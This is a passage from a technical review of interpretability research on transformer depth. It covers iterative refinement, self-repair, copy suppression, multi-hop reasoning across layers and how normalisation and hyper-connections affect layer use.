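| 1 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.031 |
| 3 | −0.125 | −0.375 | 0.008 |

Each update points in the opposite direction to the one before, yet the loss falls to a quarter of its value at every step, so this is loss refinement. It is also convergent refinement, because the updates shrink as the path approaches a fixed point. But it isn't smooth, because the path jumps back and forth across the minimum. A negative similarity between neighbouring updates therefore rules out smooth refinement in those layers, but not loss refinement.

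The example also reproduces the rescaling experiment. If we multiply the first update by (1 + α), the second becomes 0.75 + 2.25α. Doubling the first update therefore raises the second from 0.75 to 3. Removing the first changes the second to −1.5, which points the same way as the removed update. A layer that corrects whatever error remains would respond like this, even without identifying which earlier layer caused it.

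With a step size of 2.5, the updates also oppose each other, but x goes from 1 to −1.5 to 2.25 and the loss grows, so the direction of the updates alone can't establish refinement. Patrawala and colleagues did not measure the loss, so it would be useful to repeat Belrose and colleagues' gradient test in Llama 3 or OLMo.

Opposing updates are evidence against the simplest form of ensemble averaging, in which layers make independent errors. If neighbouring updates have equal lengths and a cosine of −0.2, and all other pairs are perpendicular, the squared length of their sum is about 40% smaller than if all the updates were perpendicular. Layers that cancel one another's errors this way would reduce the total error faster than layers with independent errors.

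*Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) describes a possible case of overshooting in a small transformer trained to predict the next vector in a sequence. Attention heads in its first layer wrote towards the correct vector, and heads in its third layer wrote in the opposite direction. The paper hypothesises that the early heads overestimate the answer and the later ones correct it.

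### Repair after damage

Lad and colleagues attributed part of their models' robustness to self-repair. It appears when researchers remove, or ablate, a component and later ones compensate, so by itself it doesn't show that later layers undo anything in a normal pass. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, illustrate the difference with a component that outputs x = u and a later one that adds f, so that the result is x + f:

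- With erasure, f = −x. The result is always 0.
- With pure self-repair, f = 0 while x is intact and f = u once x is missing. The result is always u.

Removing x leaves the result unchanged in both cases, but only the first network undoes anything when it is intact.

McGrath and colleagues studied a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model completing factual statements. When they replaced one attention layer's output with its output on another prompt, a later attention layer often contributed more to the original answer. Some late MLPs that had been lowering the answer's logit also lowered it less. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the network, these two responses together offset about 70% of the drop in the answer's logit. The model had been trained without dropout, so this kind of self-repair doesn't require it.

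Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied individual attention heads on ordinary text. They compared how much a head's output directly adds to the correct token's logit with how much that logit drops when the head is ablated. If a head adds 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up the other 0.3. This repair was usually incomplete, but it varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's direct effect.

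Some of this repair happens without any response from later layers. Removing a head often shortens the final state, so the last normalisation divides by a smaller number and enlarges the remaining logits. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough guide.

They also traced part of the repair to MLP neurons that oppose a head in the intact model. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also stops the neuron's subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3 and the model appears to have repaired the damage.

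*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes a head in the second-to-last layer of GPT-2 Small that lowers the logits of tokens the model is about to copy from earlier in the text. For "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" because the word has just appeared. The head attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. This behaviour accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions. It also lowers the model's overall loss, so undoing what earlier layers wrote can be a normal part of improving the answer.

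Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" because the word has just appeared. An attention head in a later layer attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. This suppression is a normal part of prediction, since it accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions and lowers the model's overall loss.

McDougall and colleagues then tested sentences that mention two people and stop just before the name of the one who receives a gift from the other. When they removed three heads that copy names, the copied name was no longer predicted, so this head and a similar one had less to suppress. That reduced suppression accounted for 39% of the self-repair by later heads. GPT-2 is one of the families whose adjacent layers don't oppose each other, yet it has heads that correct earlier ones, so comparing whole-layer updates can miss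 corrections by single heads.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, extend this explanation to self-repair more generally. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. They varied the signal in these neurons from its normal value (λ = 1) through neutral (λ = 0) to the value for the opposite answer (λ = −1). They then measured how much each of 81 later directions contributed to the verdict:

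E(λ) = own + γλ

A direction with a negative γ works against the signal. For example, with own = 0.3 and γ = −0.3, a direction contributes 0 in a normal pass and 0.3 when the signal is neutral. Its response to the signal is the same in both cases, even though it looks like an idle backup that switches on after damage.

Of the 81 directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three values of λ also predicted the contributions at values in between. This is good evidence for standing opposition in this task, but the researchers chose directions linked to words for truth and falsity, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere.

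Rushing and Nanda connect self-repair to iterative inference, which predicts that a later layer will take over when an earlier one fails. In GPT-2 Medium, they found a head whose direct effect fell when they added its output to its input, as if the job were already done. But they note that some basic heads, such as those that continue repeated sequences, don't seem to be repaired. Self-repair may therefore be limited to jobs that several layers can do.

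### Features that do not last

Content that lasts for only one layer would complicate the use of sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an internal vector c as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, plus an error e:

c = β_1 v_1 + … + β_k v_k + e

Researchers label each direction, or feature, by looking at the texts that activate it. Patrawala and colleagues point out that an autoencoder trained at one layer can't distinguish lasting features from proposals that the next layer will remove. Some features would then activate on text they have little to do with. They cite *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) for the finding that a language model rated over half of the active features as irrelevant or only vaguely related to the text. Short-lived proposals could contribute to these ratings, but so could poor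 labels or a poorly trained autoencoder. A direct test would check whether the features with vague labels are the ones the next layer removes.

The same argument applies to steering, in which researchers change a model's behaviour by adding a feature's direction to its state. Patrawala and colleagues cite the same work for steering that needed up to ten times a feature's highest normal activation, and suggest that weaker interventions may not overcome the correction. In the linear approximation, a vector along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ keeps a fraction 1 + λ of its size along that direction after the next layer. To offset the loss, we would need to multiply its strength by

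1 / (1 + λ)

This is 1.25 for an eigenvalue of −0.2 but 10 for −0.9, so correction could explain the extreme strengths only if the steering vectors lie mostly in strongly corrected directions, which the researchers haven't shown.

Stronger steering can also make models worse at following instructions. This happened with every method in a comparison described in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey. At earlier layers, increasing the strength made the target concept more prominent at first and then less so. *CircuitSteer* (2026) instead adds vectors at several successive layers to keep later layers from pulling the state back. Comparing this with single-layer steering at the same total strength would help test whether correction by later layers is the main obstacle.

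Transcoders may handle temporary content better than sparse autoencoders. A transcoder learns to predict a layer's output from its input, so it can represent a correction as a response to that input. A cross-layer transcoder can also write to several later layers, which lets one feature represent both a proposal and its removal. Patrawala and colleagues wrote in their 2025 abstract that their findings help explain why cross-layer transcoders outperform sparse autoencoders, but in the 2026 version they claim only a theoretical advantage for transcoders.

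### Correcting errors or clearing used results

A layer might also remove content because later layers no longer use it. The residual stream has limited capacity, and an intermediate result left there could interfere with later ones. Removing it would produce opposing updates without correcting any error.

*An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) reports a likely case in a four-layer transformer. One head in the first layer writes a vector that stays in the residual stream through the second layer. In the third layer, six heads together remove about 91% of it. When the researchers hid the first head's output from the inputs that these six heads copy from, 91% of the vector remained after the third layer's attention, compared with 12% normally. The later heads therefore remove the vector in response to its presence. The experiment doesn't establish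 whether the second layer used the vector, or for what.

In the models that Patrawala and colleagues studied, by contrast, removal happens mostly in the very next layer, which leaves little opportunity to use the content first. They regard this as a puzzle for the clearing explanation. But one layer may be enough, because its attention can copy the content to later positions in the text before its MLP removes it.

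Three interventions on the content that a layer is about to remove could help separate the explanations:

| Intervention | If the content is an error | If it is a used intermediate result |
|---|---|---|
| Remove it before the next layer reads it | Loss stays level or falls | Loss rises |
| Replace it with the correct value | The next layer keeps it | The next layer still removes it |
| Put it back after the next layer removes it | Loss rises | Loss changes little, unless the content interferes |

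The first is the most informative. In the gradient descent example, the second step moves back by 0.75, undoing part of the first. If we remove that part in advance, the second step ends at −0.125 instead of 0.25, and the loss is 0.008 instead of 0.031. In Q, removing the contents of the second coordinate before the last layer reads them destroys the answer, just as deleting the first layer did. Both networks have opposing updates, but only Q's answer depends on the content that its last layer removes.

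## Do multi-step problems use the layers in sequence?

The toy network Q needed its layers in order, because its last layer moved a result that its first layer had computed. Some problems seem to require any network to use its layers in order. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model that hasn't memorised the whole answer must find John Lennon before it can look up Yoko Ono. If a model solves such problems in a single pass, some of its layers must be doing compositional computation.

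### Why dependent steps need depth

If the first step of a problem is f and the second is g, the answer is g(f(x)). Part of the network can compute g only if f(x) is already in a state that it reads. A chain of k dependent steps therefore needs at least k successive sublayers (attention or MLP), and a model with L layers has only 2L. Most steps probably take more than one sublayer.

A longer prompt doesn't raise this limit. Attention in a given layer reads the states that other positions had when they entered that layer, so a result that one position computes in layer 20 can reach later positions only from layer 21 onwards. The model can get past the limit by writing an intermediate answer as text, because that text enters at the bottom of the network and every layer is available again. Csordás and colleagues describe chain of thought, in which a model writes out its steps before answering,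 as a way of moving composition from the residual stream into the text.

A model can also need less depth than the number of steps suggests. It may have memorised g(f(x)) as one fact, or it may combine steps in parallel. In a chain of eight family relations, the model can merge neighbouring pairs first ("the brother of the son" is a son), which leaves four relations, and then repeat this to get two, then one. That takes three rounds instead of seven. Facts stored in the weights are harder to combine this way, because the model can't look up a person's spouse before it has worked out who that person is.

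### How layers in large models depend on one another

Csordás and colleagues looked for sequential computation in Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers. Most of their measurements use ten random problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths questions. They first measured the length of each update relative to the state. This ratio was fairly steady through the first half of the network, dropped sharply around the middle and rose again in the last few layers. The state's gradual growth would make later updates relatively smaller, but it doesn't easily explain a sudden drop.

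The cosine between each update and the state changed at the same place. It was near zero in the first layer, mostly positive for a short stretch and then largely negative until the middle, where it turned positive. The researchers interpret negative values as layers erasing features and positive values as layers strengthening them. The negative stretch fits the opposing updates that Patrawala and colleagues found in Llama 3. But a layer can erase one feature while writing another, and this cosine doesn't show the new one.

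The skip-a-layer test measures dependence more directly. After removing layer s, the researchers let the change spread through the network and computed, for each later layer l,

‖F_l − F̄_l‖ / ‖F_l‖

where F_l is the layer's normal update and F̄_l its update after the skip. They took the maximum over positions and prompts, in case some layers matter only for rare, deep computations. Skipping a layer in the first half often changed later updates considerably. Skipping one in the second half changed them little, although it affected the current predictions about as much.

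A second version of the experiment skipped the layer only up to a chosen position and measured the effect on later positions. If the second half of the layers computed results that the model reuses later in the text, skipping them should have changed those positions. It barely did, except for a few layers near the top. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half mainly refines the current prediction. Logit lens results support this. From about the middle layer onwards, the KL divergence between the lens's prediction and the final output fell, and the overlap between their top five tokens rose sharply.

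The decoded prediction approaches the final one, which is prediction refinement. But if the layers corrected one another's remaining errors, they would respond when one of them was removed, and they respond only weakly. Their behaviour is closer to ensemble averaging, or to separate contributions that add up. The response may also be weak partly because the updates are small. Removing a small update changes the next layer's input only slightly, so even a sensitive layer would react little. Dividing each response by the size of the removed update would separate the effect of small updates from that of low sensitivity.

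The researchers then asked whether harder problems use later layers. They summarised the importance e_l of each layer for later positions as a depth score:

d = Σ l · e_l / Σ e_l

If longer chains of reasoning continue into later layers, d should rise. Tests with 20 examples per level showed no increase on either MATH, a set of competition problems graded by difficulty, or MQuAKE, whose questions chain together two to four facts.

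They also traced individual prompts by replacing one token's state at one layer with an average state, which erases the information at that position. If the model worked through a chain of sums in order across its layers, the tokens for later steps would matter until later layers, but all the tokens stopped mattering at about the middle of the network. The result for a two-hop question was less clear, but it also showed no sign of useful steps in the second half.

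Their last main experiment compared a shallow model (Qwen 2.5 1.5B, 28 layers) with a deep one (Qwen 2.5 14B, 48 layers). For every pair of layers, they trained a linear map to predict the deep model's state from the shallow model's. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, as if the deep model had stretched the same computation over more layers. If the extra layers did something new, some of the deep model's states should have had no good counterpart in the shallow model. The evidence comes from one pair of models, and a map can predict most of a state while missing a small but important new result.

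Csordás and colleagues extended the analysis to Qwen 3 and OLMo 2. Qwen 3 32B was an exception. It used all its layers, and those before about layer 40 hardly built on results from previous positions. A single layer then gathered information that many earlier layers had produced.

### Larger models, reasoning training and harder tasks

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, applied these methods to Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, including versions trained on long written reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. They used three tasks of increasing difficulty: HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation), GSM8K and AIME24 (a high-school maths contest).

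They defined effective depth, the point where the model supposedly switches from new computation to refinement, in several ways. One definition is the layer where the cosine between the update and the state turns from negative to positive. Another is the layer where the KL divergence between the logit lens's output and the final output falls below half its maximum. The table gives both as a share of the model's total depth.

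| Model | Cosine: HellaSwag | Cosine: GSM8K | Cosine: AIME24 | KL: HellaSwag | KL: GSM8K | KL: AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14B base | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| 14B, reasoning-trained | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| 32B base | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| 32B, reasoning-trained | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.91 |

Reasoning training didn't increase either measure. Hu and colleagues infer that these models reason better because they write more, not because each pass goes deeper. We would expect this from the limit on dependent steps. They also conclude that the share stays roughly constant as models grow and as tasks get harder.

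The conclusion about difficulty is less certain. In both base models, the cosine measure places the transition three layers later for the maths tasks than for HellaSwag, out of 48 or 64 layers. That may be noise, but the measures are too crude to rule out a small effect. For the 1.5B reasoning model, the KL measure places the transition at layer 1 on GSM8K, but at layers 20 and 24 on the other two tasks. The researchers acknowledge that their metrics are somewhat unstable. The two measures in the table also differ on where refinement begins. In the 32B base model, refinement takes up about 30% of the network by one measure and less than 10% by the other.

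### Intermediate answers in two-hop questions

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, looked for the intermediate answer itself in six Llama and Pythia models, using questions like the one about "Imagine". The intermediate answer, here John Lennon, is called the bridge entity. To exclude shortcuts, they dropped questions that a model could still answer without the song's name or without the words "the performer of".

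They decoded states with Patchscopes, which copies a state into a separate prompt designed to make the model describe what it represents. Patchscopes can produce a whole name and can recover entities in early layers where the logit lens finds nothing. The table shows the average layer at which Patchscopes first recovered the bridge entity at the end of its description ("Imagine") and the answer at the end of the question. It covers only questions that the models answered correctly.

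| Model | Layers | Bridge entity first decoded | Answer first decoded |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 16.2 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 16.9 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 13.5 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 30.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 13.5 |

Two dependent steps would have to happen in this order. Blocking attention from the end of the question to "Imagine" over seven consecutive layers often changed the output, so information passes from "Imagine" to the end of the question. The form of that information is less clear. In three of the models, the bridge entity became decodable at the end of the question in a later layer, on average, than the answer did. These averages come from different sets of questions, since neither entity was decodable every time, but they don't suggest that the model simply copies the name "John Lennon" across and then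 looks up the spouse.

A two-step lookup may fail if the early layers store the facts and the first step finishes late, because the remaining layers may not hold the fact that the second step needs. Biran and colleagues tested this on questions that a model got wrong even though it could produce each fact separately. They took a state from a later layer, put it back at an earlier layer and let the model continue from there. For between 32% and 66% of the errors, depending on the model and the token position, at least one choice of layers led to the correct answer.

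This shows that the models could often have answered correctly with another pass through the same layers. But the figure is probably too high an estimate of how often a late first step causes the error, because some corrections may be luck. A 40-layer model has 780 pairs of layers to try, and one success was enough to count.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". They used a cross-layer transcoder to build an approximate copy of the model from features that people can label, and traced which features influenced which. One path ran from "Dallas" to "Texas", and then from "Texas" and "capital" to "Austin". They also changed the intermediate answer, "Texas", directly.

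They then suppressed the Dallas features in the original model, which weakened the Texas features but barely affected those for naming a capital. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link from Dallas to Austin couldn't produce that answer, so the later step must use the state as an input. The model also has a direct link from Dallas to Austin, which works alongside the two-step path. Lindsey and colleagues call their cases existence proofs and say the method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

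The order becomes less clear in longer chains. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used Patchscopes to decode the hidden states of GPT-J and Llama 3 8B on MQuAKE questions that the models answered correctly. On two-hop questions, the bridge entity appeared before the final answer. On four-hop questions, Llama's final answer could be decoded at the end of the question from layer 4.2 on average, but the first bridge entity could be decoded at the question's subject only from layer 5.6. The researchers propose that early layers recall many associated entities at once, including the final answer, and that later attention selects among them. If so, the model may reach some four-hop answers by association, without completing four steps. Early decodings are noisy, but Llama's four-hop inversion remained after the researchers filtered them.

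### Average use and particular circuits

The two-hop studies and the measurements by Csordás and colleagues conflict less than their titles suggest. In the six models that Biran and colleagues studied, the answer first became decodable 38% to 51% of the way through the network. Both steps therefore tend to happen in the first half, where Csordás and colleagues found that layers depend strongly on one another. The second half still has to turn the answer into a prediction. In LLaMA 3 70B, for example, MLP updates first pointed to the predicted token at about layer 68, long after the answer became decodable.

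Csordás and colleagues also found signs of circuits that link specific layers. They removed one layer's contribution from each later layer's input separately, without letting the change spread, and the effect was strongest for a few pairs of layers. Some of these pairs were far apart, and they compare them to induction heads, which are attention heads that work with heads in earlier layers to continue a repeated sequence. A few strong links like these can coexist with many layers that act almost independently. Similar layers may also share each step, as in the functional groups that Liu and colleagues propose.

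The studies measure different things. Swapping Texas for California shows that one computation has two steps in sequence. A flat depth score means that the average position of the important layers doesn't shift as problems get longer. A model that ran a fixed two-step routine in the same layers for every question would produce both results. Researchers still disagree about whether models use more of their depth when a problem has more steps.

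### Longer chains of family relations

Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, tested whether multi-step problems use the layers in sequence by giving models short family stories. In one two-hop story, John is Michael's son and Elizabeth is John's sister. The text stops just before the word for Elizabeth's relation to Michael, and the model should continue with "daughter". Longer stories chain up to ten relations. Every answer is a single token, so the model can't write out intermediate steps.

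This avoids a weakness that Curth and colleagues point out in the earlier tests by Csordás and Hu, which both combined measurements over many answer tokens. If an answer contains written working, a hard problem may become a series of easy predictions, none of which needs unusual depth.

In most of the smaller pretrained models, the logit lens's accuracy began to rise at the same layer for short and long stories. In the largest ones, including Llama 3.1 8B and the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4-Reasoning, it began to rise several layers earlier for short stories. This suggests that longer chains take more layers, although many of the models did poorly on the task. The lens also shows only when an answer becomes readable, which may be after the model computes it.

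To follow information between positions, the researchers changed one relation in a story, which changed the model's answer. They then restored one state at a time from the original story. If restoring the state at the changed word brought back the original answer, the information was still there, and if restoring the state at the last position did, the information had arrived. The layers in between mix information across positions. In pretrained models, information generally left the changed word at an earlier layer when the story was longer. It also reached the last position earlier in longer stories made up only of siblings, but not in those with more varied relations.

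Curth and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories, using either full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights, or LoRA, which trains only small additions to the attention weights. The models learned the task with both methods, and both made mixing start earlier and finish later for longer chains.

A depth score could fail to show that pattern. Suppose a short chain equally uses layers 30 to 50, and a long one equally uses layers 20 to 60. The long chain uses about twice as many layers, but both have a depth score of 40.

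After full fine-tuning, answers to longer stories became readable with the logit lens at later layers. After LoRA, they became readable at about the same depth whatever the length, much as in the original models. Full fine-tuning also destroyed the models' general language ability, while LoRA preserved it. The researchers suggest that a general model needs many of its layers for other work, such as combining tokens into words, which leaves fewer for long chains.

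The fully fine-tuned models used more depth, but they did worse than the LoRA models on stories of 11 to 15 hops, which were longer than any in training. They may have had no layers left for the extra steps, as the researchers propose, or they may have overfitted their 1,000 training stories.

### When training produces sequential steps

Even when a task allows sequential steps, a network may not learn them. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained small two-layer transformers to sort 16 different numbers, a task that one attention layer can do alone. When they switched off the second attention layer after training, some networks still sorted perfectly and others failed completely, though the networks differed only in their random starting weights.

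In the networks that need both attention layers, the first seems to give the second an upper limit for the next number. When the researchers forced the first layer to attend to a different number, the second layer's choice moved with it. The first layer attended most to the correct number about 86% of the time, and the second about 99.5%. The second layer uses the first one's result, which makes the computation compositional, but it also turns a rough answer into a better one, so both accounts of depth can describe the same pair of layers.

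Gatmiry and colleagues also tested how long each result is needed. They removed the first attention layer's output from the residual stream as soon as the next sublayer, the first MLP, had used it. In all 17 two-stage networks, the top prediction stayed the same at least 98.5% of the time. Removing the first MLP's output just before the final readout left at least 91% of predictions unchanged in 12 networks, but at most 47% in the other five. These outputs are mostly intermediate results that the network uses and then no longer needs. The intact network doesn't always have to erase them after use, at least when it is this small.

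Networks were more likely to learn the two-stage solution on harder tasks. With numbers drawn from 1 to 64, nearly all the networks used one attention layer, but with numbers up to 512 most used both. Wider networks were less likely to use both layers. Every network with 32-dimensional states did, but none with 80-dimensional states did. When both layers' weights started at the same scale, 26% of the networks became two-stage, and all of them did when the second layer's weights started 30% larger. The two-stage networks could sort much longer lists than they had trained on, but the one-stage solution generalised better for finding the smallest number in a list.

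In larger models, the training data affects whether sequential steps appear. Csordás and colleagues trained 244-million-parameter transformers from scratch on arithmetic, and in the few examples they inspected, later steps of a calculation used later layers. The models used more of their depth when the loss applied only to the answers, perhaps because they no longer had to predict the questions, which are mostly unpredictable. Fine-tuning an existing Llama model on the same kind of arithmetic had little effect beyond the last one or two tokens before the answer.

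Models seem to learn two-step reasoning slowly from ordinary text. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) gave models a list of three birth years and three statements that one person was born in the same year as another, then asked for a year that required combining a statement with the list. It reports that transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, reached about 50% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of that advantage.

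Part of the difficulty may be that the first step's output isn't in a form the second step can use. A model that has learned to produce "John Lennon" as an answer may not have learned to use that internal result as the subject of another question. *Feature Resemblance* (2026) proves, for a simplified transformer, that two-hop reasoning emerges only if the training data also contains examples that map the bridge entity (here, John Lennon) to itself.

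Performance on multi-step problems also depends on which tokens a model is trained on. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) tested two-hop questions whose bridge entity had never appeared in a two-hop training example. A standard transformer answered almost none of them. They also built looped models that pass the bridge entity to a second round of the same layers as if it were an input token. Two of the three versions answered nearly all the questions when trained only on the answers. When the models were trained on every token, as language models are, accuracy rose and then fell. After the drop, the models could still recall both facts, but the second step no longer worked.

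## Which architectures and training objectives change refinement?

Several design choices, including the choice of training tokens, affect how a network distributes computation across its layers. Some change the residual stream, and therefore whether an intermediate state can count as a draft of the answer. Others change only the training objective.

### Image stages that change the coordinates

A convolutional residual network usually lowers the image resolution and adds channels as it gets deeper. In the 110-layer network for CIFAR-10, the state starts as 16 channels of 32×32 values, then becomes 32 channels of 16×16 and finally 64 channels of 8×8. At each boundary the update and the old state have different shapes, so the network has to convert the old state before adding:

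h_(l+1) = S h_l + F_l(h_l)

Here S is the conversion. Some versions have no skip connection at the boundary, and a convolution replaces the whole state.

Feature re-estimation can run within a stage but not easily across a stage boundary, and a logit lens can read only the last stage. The closest test of the boundaries' effect comes from Jastrzębski and colleagues, who built networks without convolutions between stages. In these networks, the large changes moved to the first residual blocks, but the networks weren't otherwise matched to the standard ones.

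Keeping the same coordinates throughout doesn't guarantee a readable draft either, as Wang and colleagues found with their 24-layer vision transformer.

### Normalisation before or after the addition

The original transformer normalised the stream after every addition, a design called post-norm:

h_(l+1) = Norm(h_l + F_l(h_l))

Most current language models use pre-norm, which doesn't rescale the residual stream itself. The choice between pre-norm and post-norm determines how much of an old contribution remains after later updates. If every update is perpendicular to the current state and equal to it in length, post-norm divides both by √2 to restore the original length. After ten more updates, a contribution has shrunk to 1/32 of its size, whereas with pre-norm it stays at full size.

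In a post-norm network, early updates reach the readout mostly through later layers, and training does less to make early layers write anything the readout can use directly. *Mix-LN* (2024) measured gradients at the start of training and found that with post-norm they were large in the late layers and almost vanished in the early ones. With pre-norm, they were smaller in the late layers than in the early ones.

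Pre-norm has a different problem, which is that the stream keeps growing. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives the basic calculation. The squared lengths of perpendicular vectors add up, so n perpendicular updates of length 1 produce a state of length √n. To overwrite that state, the next layer would need an update about √n long. The middle columns of this table show how far an update of length 1 turns the state.

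| Updates so far | Pre-norm: length of state | Pre-norm: turn from next update | With LayerNorm Scaling: length of state | With LayerNorm Scaling: turn from next update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 26.6° | 1.44 | 17.2° |
| 16 | 4 | 14.0° | 1.84 | 7.5° |
| 64 | 8 | 7.1° | 2.18 | 3.3° |

The growth also makes late layers less sensitive to earlier ones. Norm divides the state by its size, so a fixed change to a state of length 8 changes the layer's input only an eighth as much as the same change to a state of length 1.

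Training can offset this by making late updates longer. Each middle layer of Pythia-410M rotates the residual stream by about 26°. If the updates are perpendicular to the stream, the stream's norm must grow by 11% per layer, or about tenfold over 22 layers, and the updates must grow in proportion.

Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, blame pre-norm for the weakness of late layers. They prove that the variance σ² of the state's coordinates grows at least linearly and at most exponentially with depth. If the growth is exponential, the derivative of the whole network stays bounded however many layers it has, and they conclude that very deep layers act almost like the identity. But their formula for the variance corresponds to the recurrence

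σ²_(l+1) = σ²_l + σ_l

whose solution is roughly l²/4, which is quadratic. The bound on a layer's response then falls as 1/l, and the product of these bounds keeps growing with depth. Late layers become less responsive under these assumptions, but the argument doesn't show that they stop mattering.

Sun and colleagues trained two 130-million-parameter LLaMA models that differed only in where they applied normalisation. In the pre-norm model, neighbouring states became more alike with depth, and removing almost any single layer after the first barely lowered accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. In the post-norm model, the early layers were the ones that had similar states and could each be removed with little loss of accuracy. The pre-norm model probably had little accuracy to lose, which weakens the accuracy result. A pre-norm model nearly twice its size scored only 40%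 on ARC-Easy even after fine-tuning, and guessing gives about 25%.

Whether two states count as "similar" also depends on the standard used. In DeepSeek-7B, the distance between states fell below 0.2 after layer 18. This distance is the angle between the states divided by 180°, so 0.2 means 36°, which is more than a typical layer of Pythia-410M turns the state.

Sun and colleagues' remedy, LayerNorm Scaling, multiplies the normalised input of layer l by 1/√l. In a 130M-parameter model, this reduced the final layer's variance from as much as 175 to about 25. Perplexity fell from 26.73 to 25.76 at that size and from 17.02 to 15.71 at one billion parameters. Removing a late layer did more damage with the scaling than without it, which they interpret as a sign that late layers contribute more.

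The last two columns of the table make that explanation doubtful. If a layer's output shrinks in proportion to its input, scaling slows the growth of the state but shrinks the late updates even more, so each late update turns the state about half as far as before. Any increase in the use of late layers must therefore come from scaling changing what the layers learn during training. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) tested this in models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters. LayerNorm Scaling did not discernibly increase depth use, and changes to late layers affected later computation less than in the unscaled model. Models that started shallow and gained layers during training did use their depth more, even with pre-norm.

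Experiments on very deep networks support the same conclusion. *LayerRoPE* (2026) trained models with up to 512 layers using one shared learning rate. Post-norm diverged from 192 layers onwards, LayerNorm Scaling got worse beyond 96, and pre-norm improved up to 256 before getting worse at 512. Tuning the learning rate for each method didn't fix post-norm or LayerNorm Scaling. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) varied depth at a fixed width and found higher final variance and less effective layers in deeper pre-norm models. Because both changed with depth, this correlation doesn't show that higher variance makes layers less effective.

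The growth of a pre-norm stream mostly creates a misleading sign that refinement is converging. It also makes late layers respond less to one another, which favours averaging over correction. The logit lens still decodes a well-defined partial sum in a pre-norm network. The lens is also defined for post-norm networks, since a layer with a zero update would leave an already normalised state nearly unchanged, but an early state in these networks contributes little directly to the final answer.

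### Several streams in parallel

Hyper-connections replace the single residual stream with n streams, usually four. If X_l is a matrix with one stream per row, each attention or MLP sublayer computes

X_(l+1) = H_res X_l + H_postᵀ F_l(H_pre X_l)

The sublayer reads the streams using the weights in H_pre and writes to them using the weights in H_post, while H_res mixes the old streams with one another. Repeated mixing can make the streams grow or shrink without limit. DeepSeek's version, manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC), prevents this by requiring the entries of H_res to be non-negative and every row and column to sum to 1.

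The column condition has a useful consequence for lenses. Mixing moves content between streams but leaves their total unchanged, so the sum s_l of all the streams obeys

s_(l+1) = s_l + w_l F_l(H_pre X_l)

where w_l is the sum of the write weights. The total is still an ordinary residual stream. If the model adds its streams together before the unembedding, a logit lens can read that total at any depth. But the layers don't have to work on the total. If one stream holds x and another holds −x, they cancel in the sum, yet a layer that reads only one of them can still use x. An intermediate result could stay hidden this way until a late layer writes it to the total.

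Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?*, measured how DeepSeek-V4-Flash uses its four streams. This model has 284 billion parameters and 43 layers, which gives 86 sublayers. They converted the weights at each sublayer to shares p_j and computed an effective number of streams:

n_eff = 1 / Σ p_j²

On a measure that is 1 if a sublayer uses a single stream and 4 if it uses all four equally, sublayers averaged 2.0 for reading and 1.8 for writing. In the first 22 layers, the most-read stream was 0 or 1 at 32 of the 44 sublayers. In the remaining layers, it was 2 or 3 at 36 of the 42 sublayers. At 38% of all sublayers, the most-read stream was not the most-written one.

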